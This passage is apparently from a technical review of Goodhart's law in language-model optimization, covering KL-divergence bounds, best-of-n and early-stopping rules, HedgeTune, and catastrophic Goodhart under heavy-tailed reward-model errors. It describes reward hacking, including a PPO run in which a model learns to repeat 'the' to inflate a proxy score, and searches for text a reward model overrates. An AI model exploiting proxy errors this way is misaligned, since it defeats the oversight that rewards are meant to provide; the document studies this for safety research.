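The part with K is the ceiling σ√(2K) from before. The part with M has a similar proof. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed E[Z], where Z is the largest value of Vi − μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none of them is above average. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(Vi − μ)) over those responses. On average at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt, and each term of the sum has mean exp(t²σ²/2), so

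E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Jensen's inequality says that exp(tE[Z]) is no larger than E[exp(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the expression from the proof of the KL ceiling with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The ceiling rises very slowly with more data. With σ = p = 1, the gain is at most 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times more data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

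Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so n should grow in proportion to M, the amount of data. Doubling the data therefore justifies doubling n, which adds only 0.7 nats.

The recommended budget is hard to set because it depends on p, which represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. At p = 1, every compared response is a candidate answer to every prompt, while at p = 0.01 only one in a hundred is. Nobody knows the right value for a real reward model, and a hundredfold error in p changes the recommended budget by 4.6 nats.

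The bound is close to the best possible. Suppose the designer takes √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which uses about M comparisons and reveals their complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of about exp(K) suitable responses and returns the best, with a KL divergence of at most K nats. When K and p√M are large, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels give the same result for large M if the policy ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons they win.

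This formula predicts that true value will level off rather than decline. The proxy in this construction is the expected true value given the data, U = E[V | data]. A policy can only use information in the data, so its expected true value equals its expected proxy score, and further optimization never lowers true value on average. For true value to decline, the proxy must have errors that its data did not reveal, such as high scores for responses unlike any in the data. Even then, responses that were never compared are of average quality in this model, so a proxy consistent with its data could at worst return true value to the base policy's level. Several of the measured curves fell below that level, so the responses that real proxies overrate must be worse than average. This is one reason to score unfamiliar responses pessimistically.

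### Testing the data law

The 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts and trained a new proxy at each size. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n and tilting each reached on the test prompts. They fitted these peaks with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. In the noisy runs, random errors reversed about a third of the labels. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that each form explained in four of the tilting settings. Results for best-of-n were almost the same.

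| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. In statistical tests, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The difference was not significant for the smallest proxy, where log M fitted the noisy data slightly better. The two forms are hard to distinguish because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in √log M accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in log M. The choice between them also matters little in practice. If the trend continued to 30 million comparisons, the extra gain as a share of the experiment's total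 improvement would be 59% under √log M and 74% under log M.

The good fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it. Each response in the training data appeared in only one pair. If values are independent, as the theory assumes, winning one comparison raises a response's expected value by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, and adding more such pairs never increases this gain for the best available response. The test prompts were also new, so the training data contained no comparisons of their responses. The growth in the experiment must therefore come from the reward model generalizing across responses, which the theory represents only through p.

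For the same reason, the bound is not a strict ceiling for real reward models. For example, if true value depended only on response length, a few comparisons would be enough to rank every response. The recommended budget is also untested, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The experiment does establish that more preference data brings slowly diminishing returns, even when someone with access to gold scores picks the best n every time.

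### Using a bound on how wrong the proxy is

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from a limit on how much the proxy and the true objective can differ. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects a reward that depends on both. The agent's *return* is its total reward, with later rewards discounted. The proxy and the true objective are two reward functions for the same process.

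Their main tool is the *occupancy measure*, which lists, for every pair of state and action, the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Optimizing the proxy means moving through this polytope in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

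Inside the solid, the path runs straight along the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, true return rises as well. (Both directions are measured within the space the solid occupies, and an angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.) Eventually the path reaches a face and turns to follow it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, but true return may fall in that direction. True return can therefore switch from rising to falling where the path turns, although neither reward function has changed.

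For example, suppose the proxy and true rewards are 30° apart and the path meets a face whose perpendicular is 20° from the proxy. The path then slides along the face at 70° to the proxy. The proxy return still rises, but at only cos 70° ≈ 0.34 of its previous rate per unit of distance. If the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy from this new direction, it is 100° from the path, so true return falls. If the true reward were only 10° from the proxy on that side, the angle would be 80° and true return would keep rising.

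The stopping rule generalizes this calculation. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, where θ is at most 90°. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. True return can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

(increase in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the highest possible rate of increase)

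With θ = 30°, the designer stops once the proxy return rises at less than half of its highest possible rate. Along a path of steepest ascent this rate never increases, so the rule stops at the point with the best worst-case true return on that path. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round and would continue exactly when it should stop. The theorem has it right.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on grid worlds, grids with a cliff to avoid, trees and random processes. They blended random pairs of reward functions to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without early stopping, but never fell when they used the rule.

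Early stopping lost an average of 10% of the true return in random processes, 20–21% in trees, about 30% in ordinary grid worlds and 44% in the cliff grids. The rule guards against every reward function within θ of the proxy, and when it stops, the return under most of them would still rise if optimization continued. Even where true return would have fallen, stopping early often lost more return than it saved. A line fitted to those cases suggests that the rule helped on average only when the fall it prevented exceeded about 21% of the full range of true return, though individual cases varied widely around that line. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for situations where avoiding a decline is essential.

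In these tests, the rule also had the exact angle θ, which a real designer would have to estimate, perhaps by asking experts to evaluate some of the policies. Overestimating θ only makes the designer stop earlier than necessary, but underestimating it can be as bad as optimizing without any rule. The calculation also needs the occupancy measure, which has far too many entries to list for a language model, although sampled behaviour can give a rough, noisy approximation.

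Another weakness of the angle is that it ignores how likely each outcome is under the base policy. The example with three outputs A, B and C has only one state, so the occupancy measure is the three probabilities. These must add up to one, so only differences between scores matter. Subtracting the average from each set of scores leaves (0.04, −0.10, 0.06) for the proxy and about (0.27, −0.03, −0.23) for true value. The products of matching entries sum to zero, so the angle is exactly 90°. The correlation under the base policy is nevertheless 0.88, because it gives little weight to C, which is rare, while the angle weights all three outputs equally.

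Steepest ascent also treats them equally. Starting from the base policy, it shifts probability from B to both A and C, and adds more to C than to A. When B's probability reaches zero, the policy outputs A 69% of the time and C 31% of the time. Its true value is then 0.743, the same as at the start, and later falls to 0.4. Exponential tilting on the same proxy reaches a true value of 0.862, because it multiplies existing probabilities and so adds little to C, which starts at 2%. A good base policy thus provides protection that the angle does not measure, and the rule can forbid optimization that would have helped.

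The rule may be more useful as a signal to collect more information. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure that optimizes until the rule's stopping condition is met, obtains a better proxy with a smaller angle θ, and then continues. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward if the proxies keep improving until θ reaches zero. The procedure resembles retraining the reward model between rounds, but it is theoretical and includes a test for when to retrain.

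### Using a small set of true scores

A designer who can obtain true scores for some outputs can estimate the curve of true value directly. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It starts from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and replaces each proxy score with its rank r. If V(r) is the average true value at rank r, the expected true value under best-of-n is the integral of V(r) times the density n·r^(n−1). HedgeTune treats n as a continuous number and searches for the point where the derivative of this integral is zero:

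∫ V(r)(1 + n log r) r^(n−1) dr = 0

A root-finding method such as bisection solves the equation, and rounding the answer gives n. The algorithm needs only the scores, not access to the model that produced the outputs.

HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n samples and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λU). At λ = 0 this is the base policy, and for very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. Adjusting λ with n fixed therefore gives the designer finer control than changing n.

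Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and made the proxy rank the top-scoring ones in the wrong order. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ kept the gold score near its peak as n grew. Optimizing some proxies lowered the gold score from the start, and for these the best choice was not to optimize. Later tests used proxies with up to 8 billion parameters on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of exam questions with known answers.

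True scores are easy to get on tasks with known answers. On other tasks, the scores have to come from people or a stronger model. If they come from a model, HedgeTune finds the peak of that model's score, which may not be the peak of true value. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the same idea to several language models and reward models at once, using a small set of true scores to set the weight of each. The tuned combination kept improving as the number of samples grew and did better than best-of-n.

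A small set of true scores may not be enough if the labeled outputs come from the base policy, because few of them have the high ranks that best-of-n selects. Under a standard approximation for weighted samples, M such labels are equivalent to about M(2n − 1)/n² labels on outputs that best-of-n chose. A thousand labels are then equivalent to about 31 at n = 64 and only 2 at n = 1,000. With 31 labels and a true value that is either 0 or 1, the standard error is about 0.09, which could easily hide a moderate decline.

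Labeling the outputs that best-of-n selects avoids this loss, because each label then gets full weight in the estimate for that n. Proxy scores are easy to obtain, so a designer can also score a large pool of outputs with the proxy, use most of the true labels on the highest-ranked ones, and then correct for the uneven sampling.

### When true value has more than one peak

HedgeTune looks for a single root because of the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues that true value has at most one turning point under best-of-n. The earlier counterexample to this theorem needed very large n, but the theorem also fails at commonly used values of n. Suppose true value is 1 for outputs with proxy ranks from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.97 to 0.995, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n picks an output with a rank between a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, which gives the following results.

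| n | KL (nats) | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 4.71 | 0.22 |

True value peaks at n = 2, falls to about half of the base policy's level at n = 8, reaches a higher peak of 0.59 at n = 71 and then falls again. HedgeTune's equation therefore has three solutions, near n = 1.6, 8.2 and 70.9. A root-finding method could return any of them depending on where it starts, and the middle one is a local minimum of true value.

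The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Roughly, if a fixed function changes sign once, its average under best-of-n changes sign at most once as n varies. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to true value multiplied by (1/n + log r), but that product changes with n, so the theorem does not apply. In their slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, they do not correct the error. They again state that expected true value has at most one extremum, and they present HedgeTune as a consequence.

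A corrected version needs a condition on V(r). If V(r) is smooth, integrating by parts gives

expected true value = V(1) − ∫ V′(r) rⁿ dr

and differentiating with respect to n gives

rate of change = ∫ V′(r) |log r| rⁿ dr

Now n appears only in rⁿ. Suppose V(r) rises up to some rank m and then falls. Dividing the rate of change by mⁿ doesn't change its sign, and it replaces rⁿ with (r/m)ⁿ. Below m, V′ is positive and (r/m)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so the positive part of the integral gets smaller. Above m, V′ is negative and (r/m)ⁿ grows, so the negative part gets larger in magnitude. The rate of change can therefore cross zero only once, from positive to negative, so true value has at most one peak.

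Because V′(r)|log r| is a fixed function, Karlin's theorem extends this result: expected true value cannot change direction more often than V(r) does. In the counterexample, V(r) goes up, down, up and down again, so it changes direction three times, as does expected true value. The same limit applies to exponential tilting.

A designer who raises n step by step and stops at the first decline will therefore find the best n if V(r) rises and then falls. Otherwise, the designer may stop too early. In the counterexample, the designer would stop at n = 2 with a true value of 0.45 and miss 0.59. Stopping at the first decline is still cautious, because a designer who stops too early only misses a gain. Testing only a few widely spaced values is riskier. Someone who tried n = 1 and n = 64 would see a clear improvement and might assume that n = 8 was also safe.

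Similarly, Khalaf and colleagues found that with some proxies, the gold score fell or stayed flat at small and moderate n and then rose at large n, a pattern they call "reward grokking". Stopping at the first decline would have missed the later rise.

With best-of-n, one pool of outputs with true scores is enough to estimate the whole curve of true score against n, so there is little reason to search step by step. With reinforcement learning, the designer can save checkpoints, train somewhat past the first decline in the measured true score, and keep the best checkpoint. Training past the first decline also guards against stopping because of a random dip in a noisy measurement.

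Multiple peaks are less likely when the same n is used for many prompts. The relevant quantity is then V(r) averaged over those prompts, and averaging smooths out reversals that occur at different ranks on different prompts. This is consistent with the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, which were smooth only on average. Choosing a separate n for each prompt would lose this smoothing.

A designer can check the condition by plotting average true value against proxy rank, but the plot covers only the ranks in the sample. A thousand outputs from the base policy will include about one from the top thousandth by proxy rank. At n = 1,000, best-of-n selects an output in that top thousandth 63% of the time, so the designer can learn almost nothing from the plot about whether true value declines there.

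## Testing whether extreme proxy errors defeat a KL limit

When the outputs that matter are too rare to label, designers usually rely on a KL limit. A policy close to the base policy should rarely produce outputs that the base policy almost never produces, so proxy errors on those outputs should do little damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this reasoning fails when the proxy error X is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an extremely high expected proxy score at almost no KL divergence, but their true value is no higher than the base policy's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

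### Why a heavy tail makes a high score cheap

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any quantity that is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean under the base policy. It states that for any target mean and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget gives the quantity a mean above the target.

The proof constructs such a policy. Shift X so that its mean under the base policy is zero, choose a number c and a large threshold t, and let q be the base policy's probability of an output with X > t. The new policy gives these outputs a total probability of p = c/t. It does so by multiplying the probability of each one by p/q and the probability of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The mean of X rises by

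(p − q)(E0[X | X > t] − E0[X | X ≤ t])

The average above the threshold is more than t, and the average below it is at most zero, so the rise is more than (p − q)t = c − tq. Because X has a finite mean, tq goes to zero as t grows. The rise is therefore at least about c. The divergence is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The second term is negative when p > q, and p is less than 1, so the divergence is at most (c/t) log(1/q). Because the tail is heavy, for any positive a, q is larger than exp(−at) once t is large enough, which makes the divergence less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

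Suppose that P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, and let c = 10. Outputs above t have an average error of 1.5t, so moving a probability of 10/t onto them raises the expected error by nearly 15. The last column of the table shows the KL divergence of the same move when the tail is exponential, with P(X > t) = exp(−t). In that case, the move raises the expected error by about 10.

| Threshold t | Probability moved | Base probability above t, for t⁻³ | KL for t⁻³ (nats) | KL for exp(−t) (nats) |
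|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The exponential tail is the borderline case. A tenfold higher threshold t makes log(1/q) ten times larger, but such outputs occur a tenth as often, and the two effects on the KL divergence cancel. With a normal tail, the divergence grows in proportion to t. With the t⁻³ tail, log(1/q) grows only with the logarithm of t, so rarer and more extreme outputs produce the same expected error with less divergence. Moving slightly more probability to these outputs, such as t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, makes the expected error grow without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

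Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. The construction reweights whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. The model can still reproduce the reweighted distribution exactly if each next token's probability is its share among the reweighted responses that begin with the text so far. The divergence of the whole response is the sum of the expected divergences of the token choices, so when the total is tiny, the expected penalty at each token is tiny too. The theorem assumes that actions have no random consequences and that the score depends only on the finished text.

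### A missing gain and a loss are different

What happens to true value under these policies? If V is light-tailed, almost nothing. Theorem 2 is that when a quantity is light-tailed, its mean under any policy approaches its base-policy mean as the divergence goes to zero. The entropy inequality behind the σ√(2K) bound gives a short proof. For any positive s,

Eπ[V] − E0[V] ≤ K/s + (1/s) log E0[exp(s(V − E0[V]))]

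When the upper tail of V is light, the second term is finite for small s and approaches zero as s does. We can therefore make the whole right side as small as we like by choosing a small s and then a much smaller K.

Together, the theorems imply that when the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy can have a huge expected proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and almost no gain in true value. In the example with t = 10,000, the policy behaves differently from the base policy in at most one response in a thousand, so if true value lies between 0 and 1, its expectation can change by at most 0.001. "Catastrophic" therefore refers to the optimization's failure to improve true value, and the resulting policy is about as good as the base policy.

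A large loss at small KL requires a heavy lower tail of V. Kwa and colleagues define heavy tails only for large positive values, so the lower tail has to meet the same condition separately. If P(V < −t) = t⁻³, the construction works in reverse, and a policy within 0.0003 nats of the base policy can lower expected true value by 15 by causing an enormous disaster once in 100,000 responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that overlooking such disasters is enough to give a proxy a heavy-tailed error. Since X = U − V, the lower tail of true value becomes the upper tail of the error, even when the proxy scores look unremarkable.

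### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorems 1 and 3 show that these policies exist, not that training will produce one. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the usual objective of expected proxy score minus a KL penalty has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence is more likely to keep growing along with the proxy score than to shrink to zero. If it does grow, true value might grow too.

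Reinforcement learning would struggle to find such extreme errors, because it raises the probability of responses it has sampled, and the base policy in the example exceeds t = 10,000 about once in 10¹² responses. If training did sample one, its score would stand out in the logs, whereas someone who watched only the finished policy could easily miss a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 responses. An optimizer that could identify high-scoring responses without sampling them would avoid both the long search and the warning in the logs.

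Kwa and colleagues expect the problem to be more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. Suppose the divergence is limited to 0.02 nats and V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Using all of that divergence to favor better responses raises the proxy by at most 0.2, while using it to favor responses with rare, extreme proxy errors raises the proxy by 15 or more. An optimizer that could find those responses would favor them.

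The paper also reports a PPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with an artificial heavy-tailed error. A reward model stood in for true value, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the response contained the word "the". An adaptive penalty targeted a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote fairly normal text with too many uses of "the". By the end, it mostly repeated the word, with proxy scores above a billion. This error was easy for PPO to find because every extra "the" raised the score, so the policy could improve gradually. The paper doesn't give the final KL divergence, so the run shows that training can exploit a heavy-tailed error, but not that it can do so with almost no divergence.

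Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the tail in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They raised the size of each proxy score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result with GRPO and a KL penalty. With the higher powers, the gold score rose and then collapsed as divergence grew, while the proxy score generally kept rising. The transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher, so best-of-n would have picked the same responses at every power. Whether an error is heavy-tailed therefore depends on the scale of the score, which matters under a KL penalty but not for best-of-n. However, they kept the penalty coefficient at 1 throughout, and large powers also enlarge every score above 1, so some of the collapse may have happened because the penalty became weak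 relative to the scores.

A designer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the proxy. If scores span a range of length L, the σ√(2K) bound caps the gain at 0.1L for a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping the proxy can introduce error when true value is heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. A trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

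### Errors that are independent of true value

The paper's favourable results assume that the error X is independent of true value V under the base policy. Tilting then never lowers expected true value, because V and X stay independent. For this to hold at every strength of optimization, E0[exp(λV)] and E0[exp(λX)] must be finite for every positive λ, which means the upper tails of V and X must be lighter than every exponential.

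Theorem 4 states that if X and V are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, expected true value grows without bound as the KL penalty goes to zero. The theorem also needs X and V to be independent. Its printed statement omits this requirement, although the paper's later discussion includes it. Without independence, the claim is false. Let V be a standard normal variable and X = −2V, so that U = −V. All the printed conditions hold, yet the tilted policy has an expected true value of −λ, which falls without limit as the penalty goes to zero. The proof relies on outputs in the upper half by proxy score having at least average true value, but in this example a higher proxy score means a lower true value.

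The tail condition in Theorem 4 is also slightly too weak. An exponential error with P(X > t) = exp(−t) counts as light-tailed, but the tilt exists only for λ < 1. If the true value V is an independent standard normal variable, its mean under the tilt is λ, so it never gains more than one standard deviation, however large the KL limit. The rest of the optimization increases the error.

Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that picks at random among outputs with a proxy score of at least t. They suggest it as a model of a *satisficing* agent, one that accepts any sufficiently good option. An output with true value v passes the threshold if its error X is at least t − v, so the effect on true value depends on how quickly the tail of X falls. The table shows how many times more likely an output with true value 1 is to pass than one with true value 0.

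| Independent error | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | True value as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 14,800 | Approaches its upper limit, if it has one |
| Exponential, exp(−t) | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off if V has a lighter tail |
| Power law, t⁻³ | 2.0 | 1.4 | Returns to the base policy's level if V has a much lighter tail |

Theorem 6 covers errors for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, such as normally distributed errors. Expected true value then grows without limit if V has no upper limit. Theorem 5 covers *subexponential* errors, a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed errors, in which a large sum of two independent errors is almost always due to one of them. If the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, expected true value returns to its starting level, because high scores come almost entirely from large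 errors, which are about equally likely whatever the true value. Unlike the policies in Theorem 1, thresholding reaches this point only at a large KL divergence, since its KL divergence is the log of one over the probability of passing.

Best-of-n behaved the same way in a simulation. Kwa and colleagues drew V and X independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of X in all but one kind of case, and took the best of up to 65,536 samples. True value kept rising when the errors were normally distributed. When they followed a log-normal or Student's t-distribution, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined. It never rose noticeably above zero when they followed the Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails and infinite variance.

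Even in the favourable case, the gains come slowly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-n when V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the proxy is V plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. For large n, the chance of selecting a wrong answer falls roughly as exp(−√(2 log n)/σ). With σ = 1, going from a thousand samples to a million reduces that chance by a factor of only about five.

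El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe these cases by the correlation between U and V among the top fraction α of outputs. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* when this correlation approaches zero and *strong* when it becomes negative. With normal errors, the effect is very weak because the correlation shrinks only like 1/√(log(1/α)). If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain point and true value levels off. With a power-law error, true value rises, then falls sharply back to its starting level. The correlation becomes negative because a power-law error that must exceed a high threshold exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that threshold. Outputs with low true value need larger errors to reach the top fraction, so they overshoot by more and end up with the highest scores.

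For the uniform and power-law case, harm is estimated to start when the selected fraction, α, is about as small as ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true value. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 could then safely be used to select the top 49% but no smaller fraction, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the distribution of true value, V. When ε is 1/256 and V also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, the decline is calculated to start near the top one in four million rather than the top one in 256. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 and more optimization makes the proxy better. Numerical results with a log-normal error suggested that true value can rise, fall and rise again, but this was not proved.

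In all of these cases, independent errors can eliminate the whole benefit of optimization, but they cannot push true value below the base policy's level. Suppose the density ratio w increases with the proxy score, as it does for tilting, thresholding and best-of-n. For an output with true value v, the average of w(v + X) over an independent error X then also increases with v. The covariance between V and w therefore cannot be negative, and neither can the gain in true value.

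### Errors that depend on true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They begin with jointly normal V and X, with variances a and b and covariance k. If both means are zero, the ordinary regression formula gives

E[V | U = u] = u(a + k)/(a + b + 2k)

When k = 0, this becomes a/(a + b), the share Gao and colleagues derived for independent noise. If true value varies more than the error, a + k is always positive, so true value rises with the proxy without limit. But the correlation between U and V among the top scores still goes to zero, and they call this combination *benign* Goodhart. A designer who watched only that correlation would wrongly think the proxy had stopped working.

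They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but this holds only for jointly normal variables with a > b. With a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy score lowers true value by 0.25. They also report that negative covariance is good for true value and positive covariance is bad. That is correct at a fixed proxy score when a > b, but a KL budget usually reverses it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, raising k from 0 to 0.25 lowers true value per unit of proxy score from 0.80 to 0.71, but it raises the correlation between U and V from 0.89 to 0.94, and the gain in true value at a given KL is proportional to that correlation.

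It might seem enough for the proxy to be unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. V is a standard normal variable, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At high thresholds, nearly all the outputs that pass come from the noisy middle group, so expected true value cannot grow without limit as it would with independent noise. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, since within the noisy group the better outputs still pass more often.)

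A small change to the example with right and wrong answers produces an actual decline. Half of the base policy's answers are right, and the proxy error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Selecting at random among answers above a threshold gives these results.

| Proxy threshold | KL (nats) | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
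| 1.1 | 1.06 | 67% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 63% |
| 3 | 3.78 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.96 | 26% |
| 5 | 8.38 | 7% |

The proxy is unbiased, right answers score higher on average, and every distribution is normal. True value still peaks at about 1 nat of KL divergence, returns to its starting level at 3.8 nats and then keeps falling, because the highest scores come from the kind of answer on which the proxy is noisiest. Under exponential tilting, true value likewise peaks at λ = 0.8 and is back to its starting level at λ = 1.6. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n in these terms, comparing the highest score among the right answers with the highest among the wrong ones.

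When the error is both heavy-tailed and dependent on true value, the outcome can be far worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an unbiased error with the same variance at every level of true value but a heavier tail at lower levels. Expected true value among the top scores goes to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true value V is exponential with mean 1 and large errors X occur mostly where V is small, with P(X > x | V) = exp(−V(x^m − 1)) for x ≥ 1 and m > 1. Averaged over V, the error has a power-law tail, x^(−m). Among outputs with X > x, true value is still exponential, but with mean x^(−m). At x = 10 that mean is 0.01 for m = 2 and 0.001 for m = 3, so true value falls further when the error's tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word "strong" only for cases like this, in which true value goes to its minimum, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use it for a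 decline that ends at the base policy's level.

If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments would have kept rising under tilting, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depend on true value, perhaps because the responses that get wrongly high scores from a reward model also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors. Independent heavy-tailed errors could explain why a gold score would fall back to the base policy's level, but not why some curves fell below it. This argument is stronger for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning can also damage responses in ways unrelated to the proxy. When a reward model's scores are light-tailed, the best explanation for a decline is that its errors depend on true value.

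*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from a formula for how errors at each level of true value affect the trade-off with KL. Errors on the best responses matter most, and a reward model that ranks those correctly can guide training well even if it is unreliable on poor responses. The analysis assumes the proxy score is a function of true value, so a poor response cannot get an extreme score by chance, whereas it can in the example with noisy wrong answers.

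In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David cite this mathematical work to argue that strong Goodhart "plausibly represents the default" under strong optimization, because a real error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. Independence probably does fail in practice. It is sufficient for safety, but the jointly normal case shows that it isn't necessary. The theorems don't establish how often dependence is harmful, which can only be determined by measurement.

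### Testing the tails of reward models

The simplest test is a *Q–Q plot*, which plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution. Points on a straight line indicate a good match, and an upward bend at the right end indicates a heavier tail than the reference. The relevant reference here is the exponential distribution, because it marks the boundary between light and heavy tails.

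Researchers use the *Hill estimator* to look for a power law. They divide each of the k highest scores by the next score below that group, then average the logs of these ratios. If the probability of a score above t falls as t⁻³, the average should settle near 1/3 over a range of k. For a light tail, it doesn't settle at any positive value. Neither method reveals much about scores that never appear in the sample, so researchers also run automated searches for text that a reward model scores unusually highly.

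Kwa and colleagues applied these methods to two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on the Llama text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier on the exponential plot, but random text is a much less realistic base policy than Llama 2 7B-chat.

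The search found a sequence that Starling scored at 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would use 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures.) Thirteen nats would be enough to pick the best of several hundred thousand responses, which would raise the average far more, so this particular sequence was an inefficient way to increase the score.

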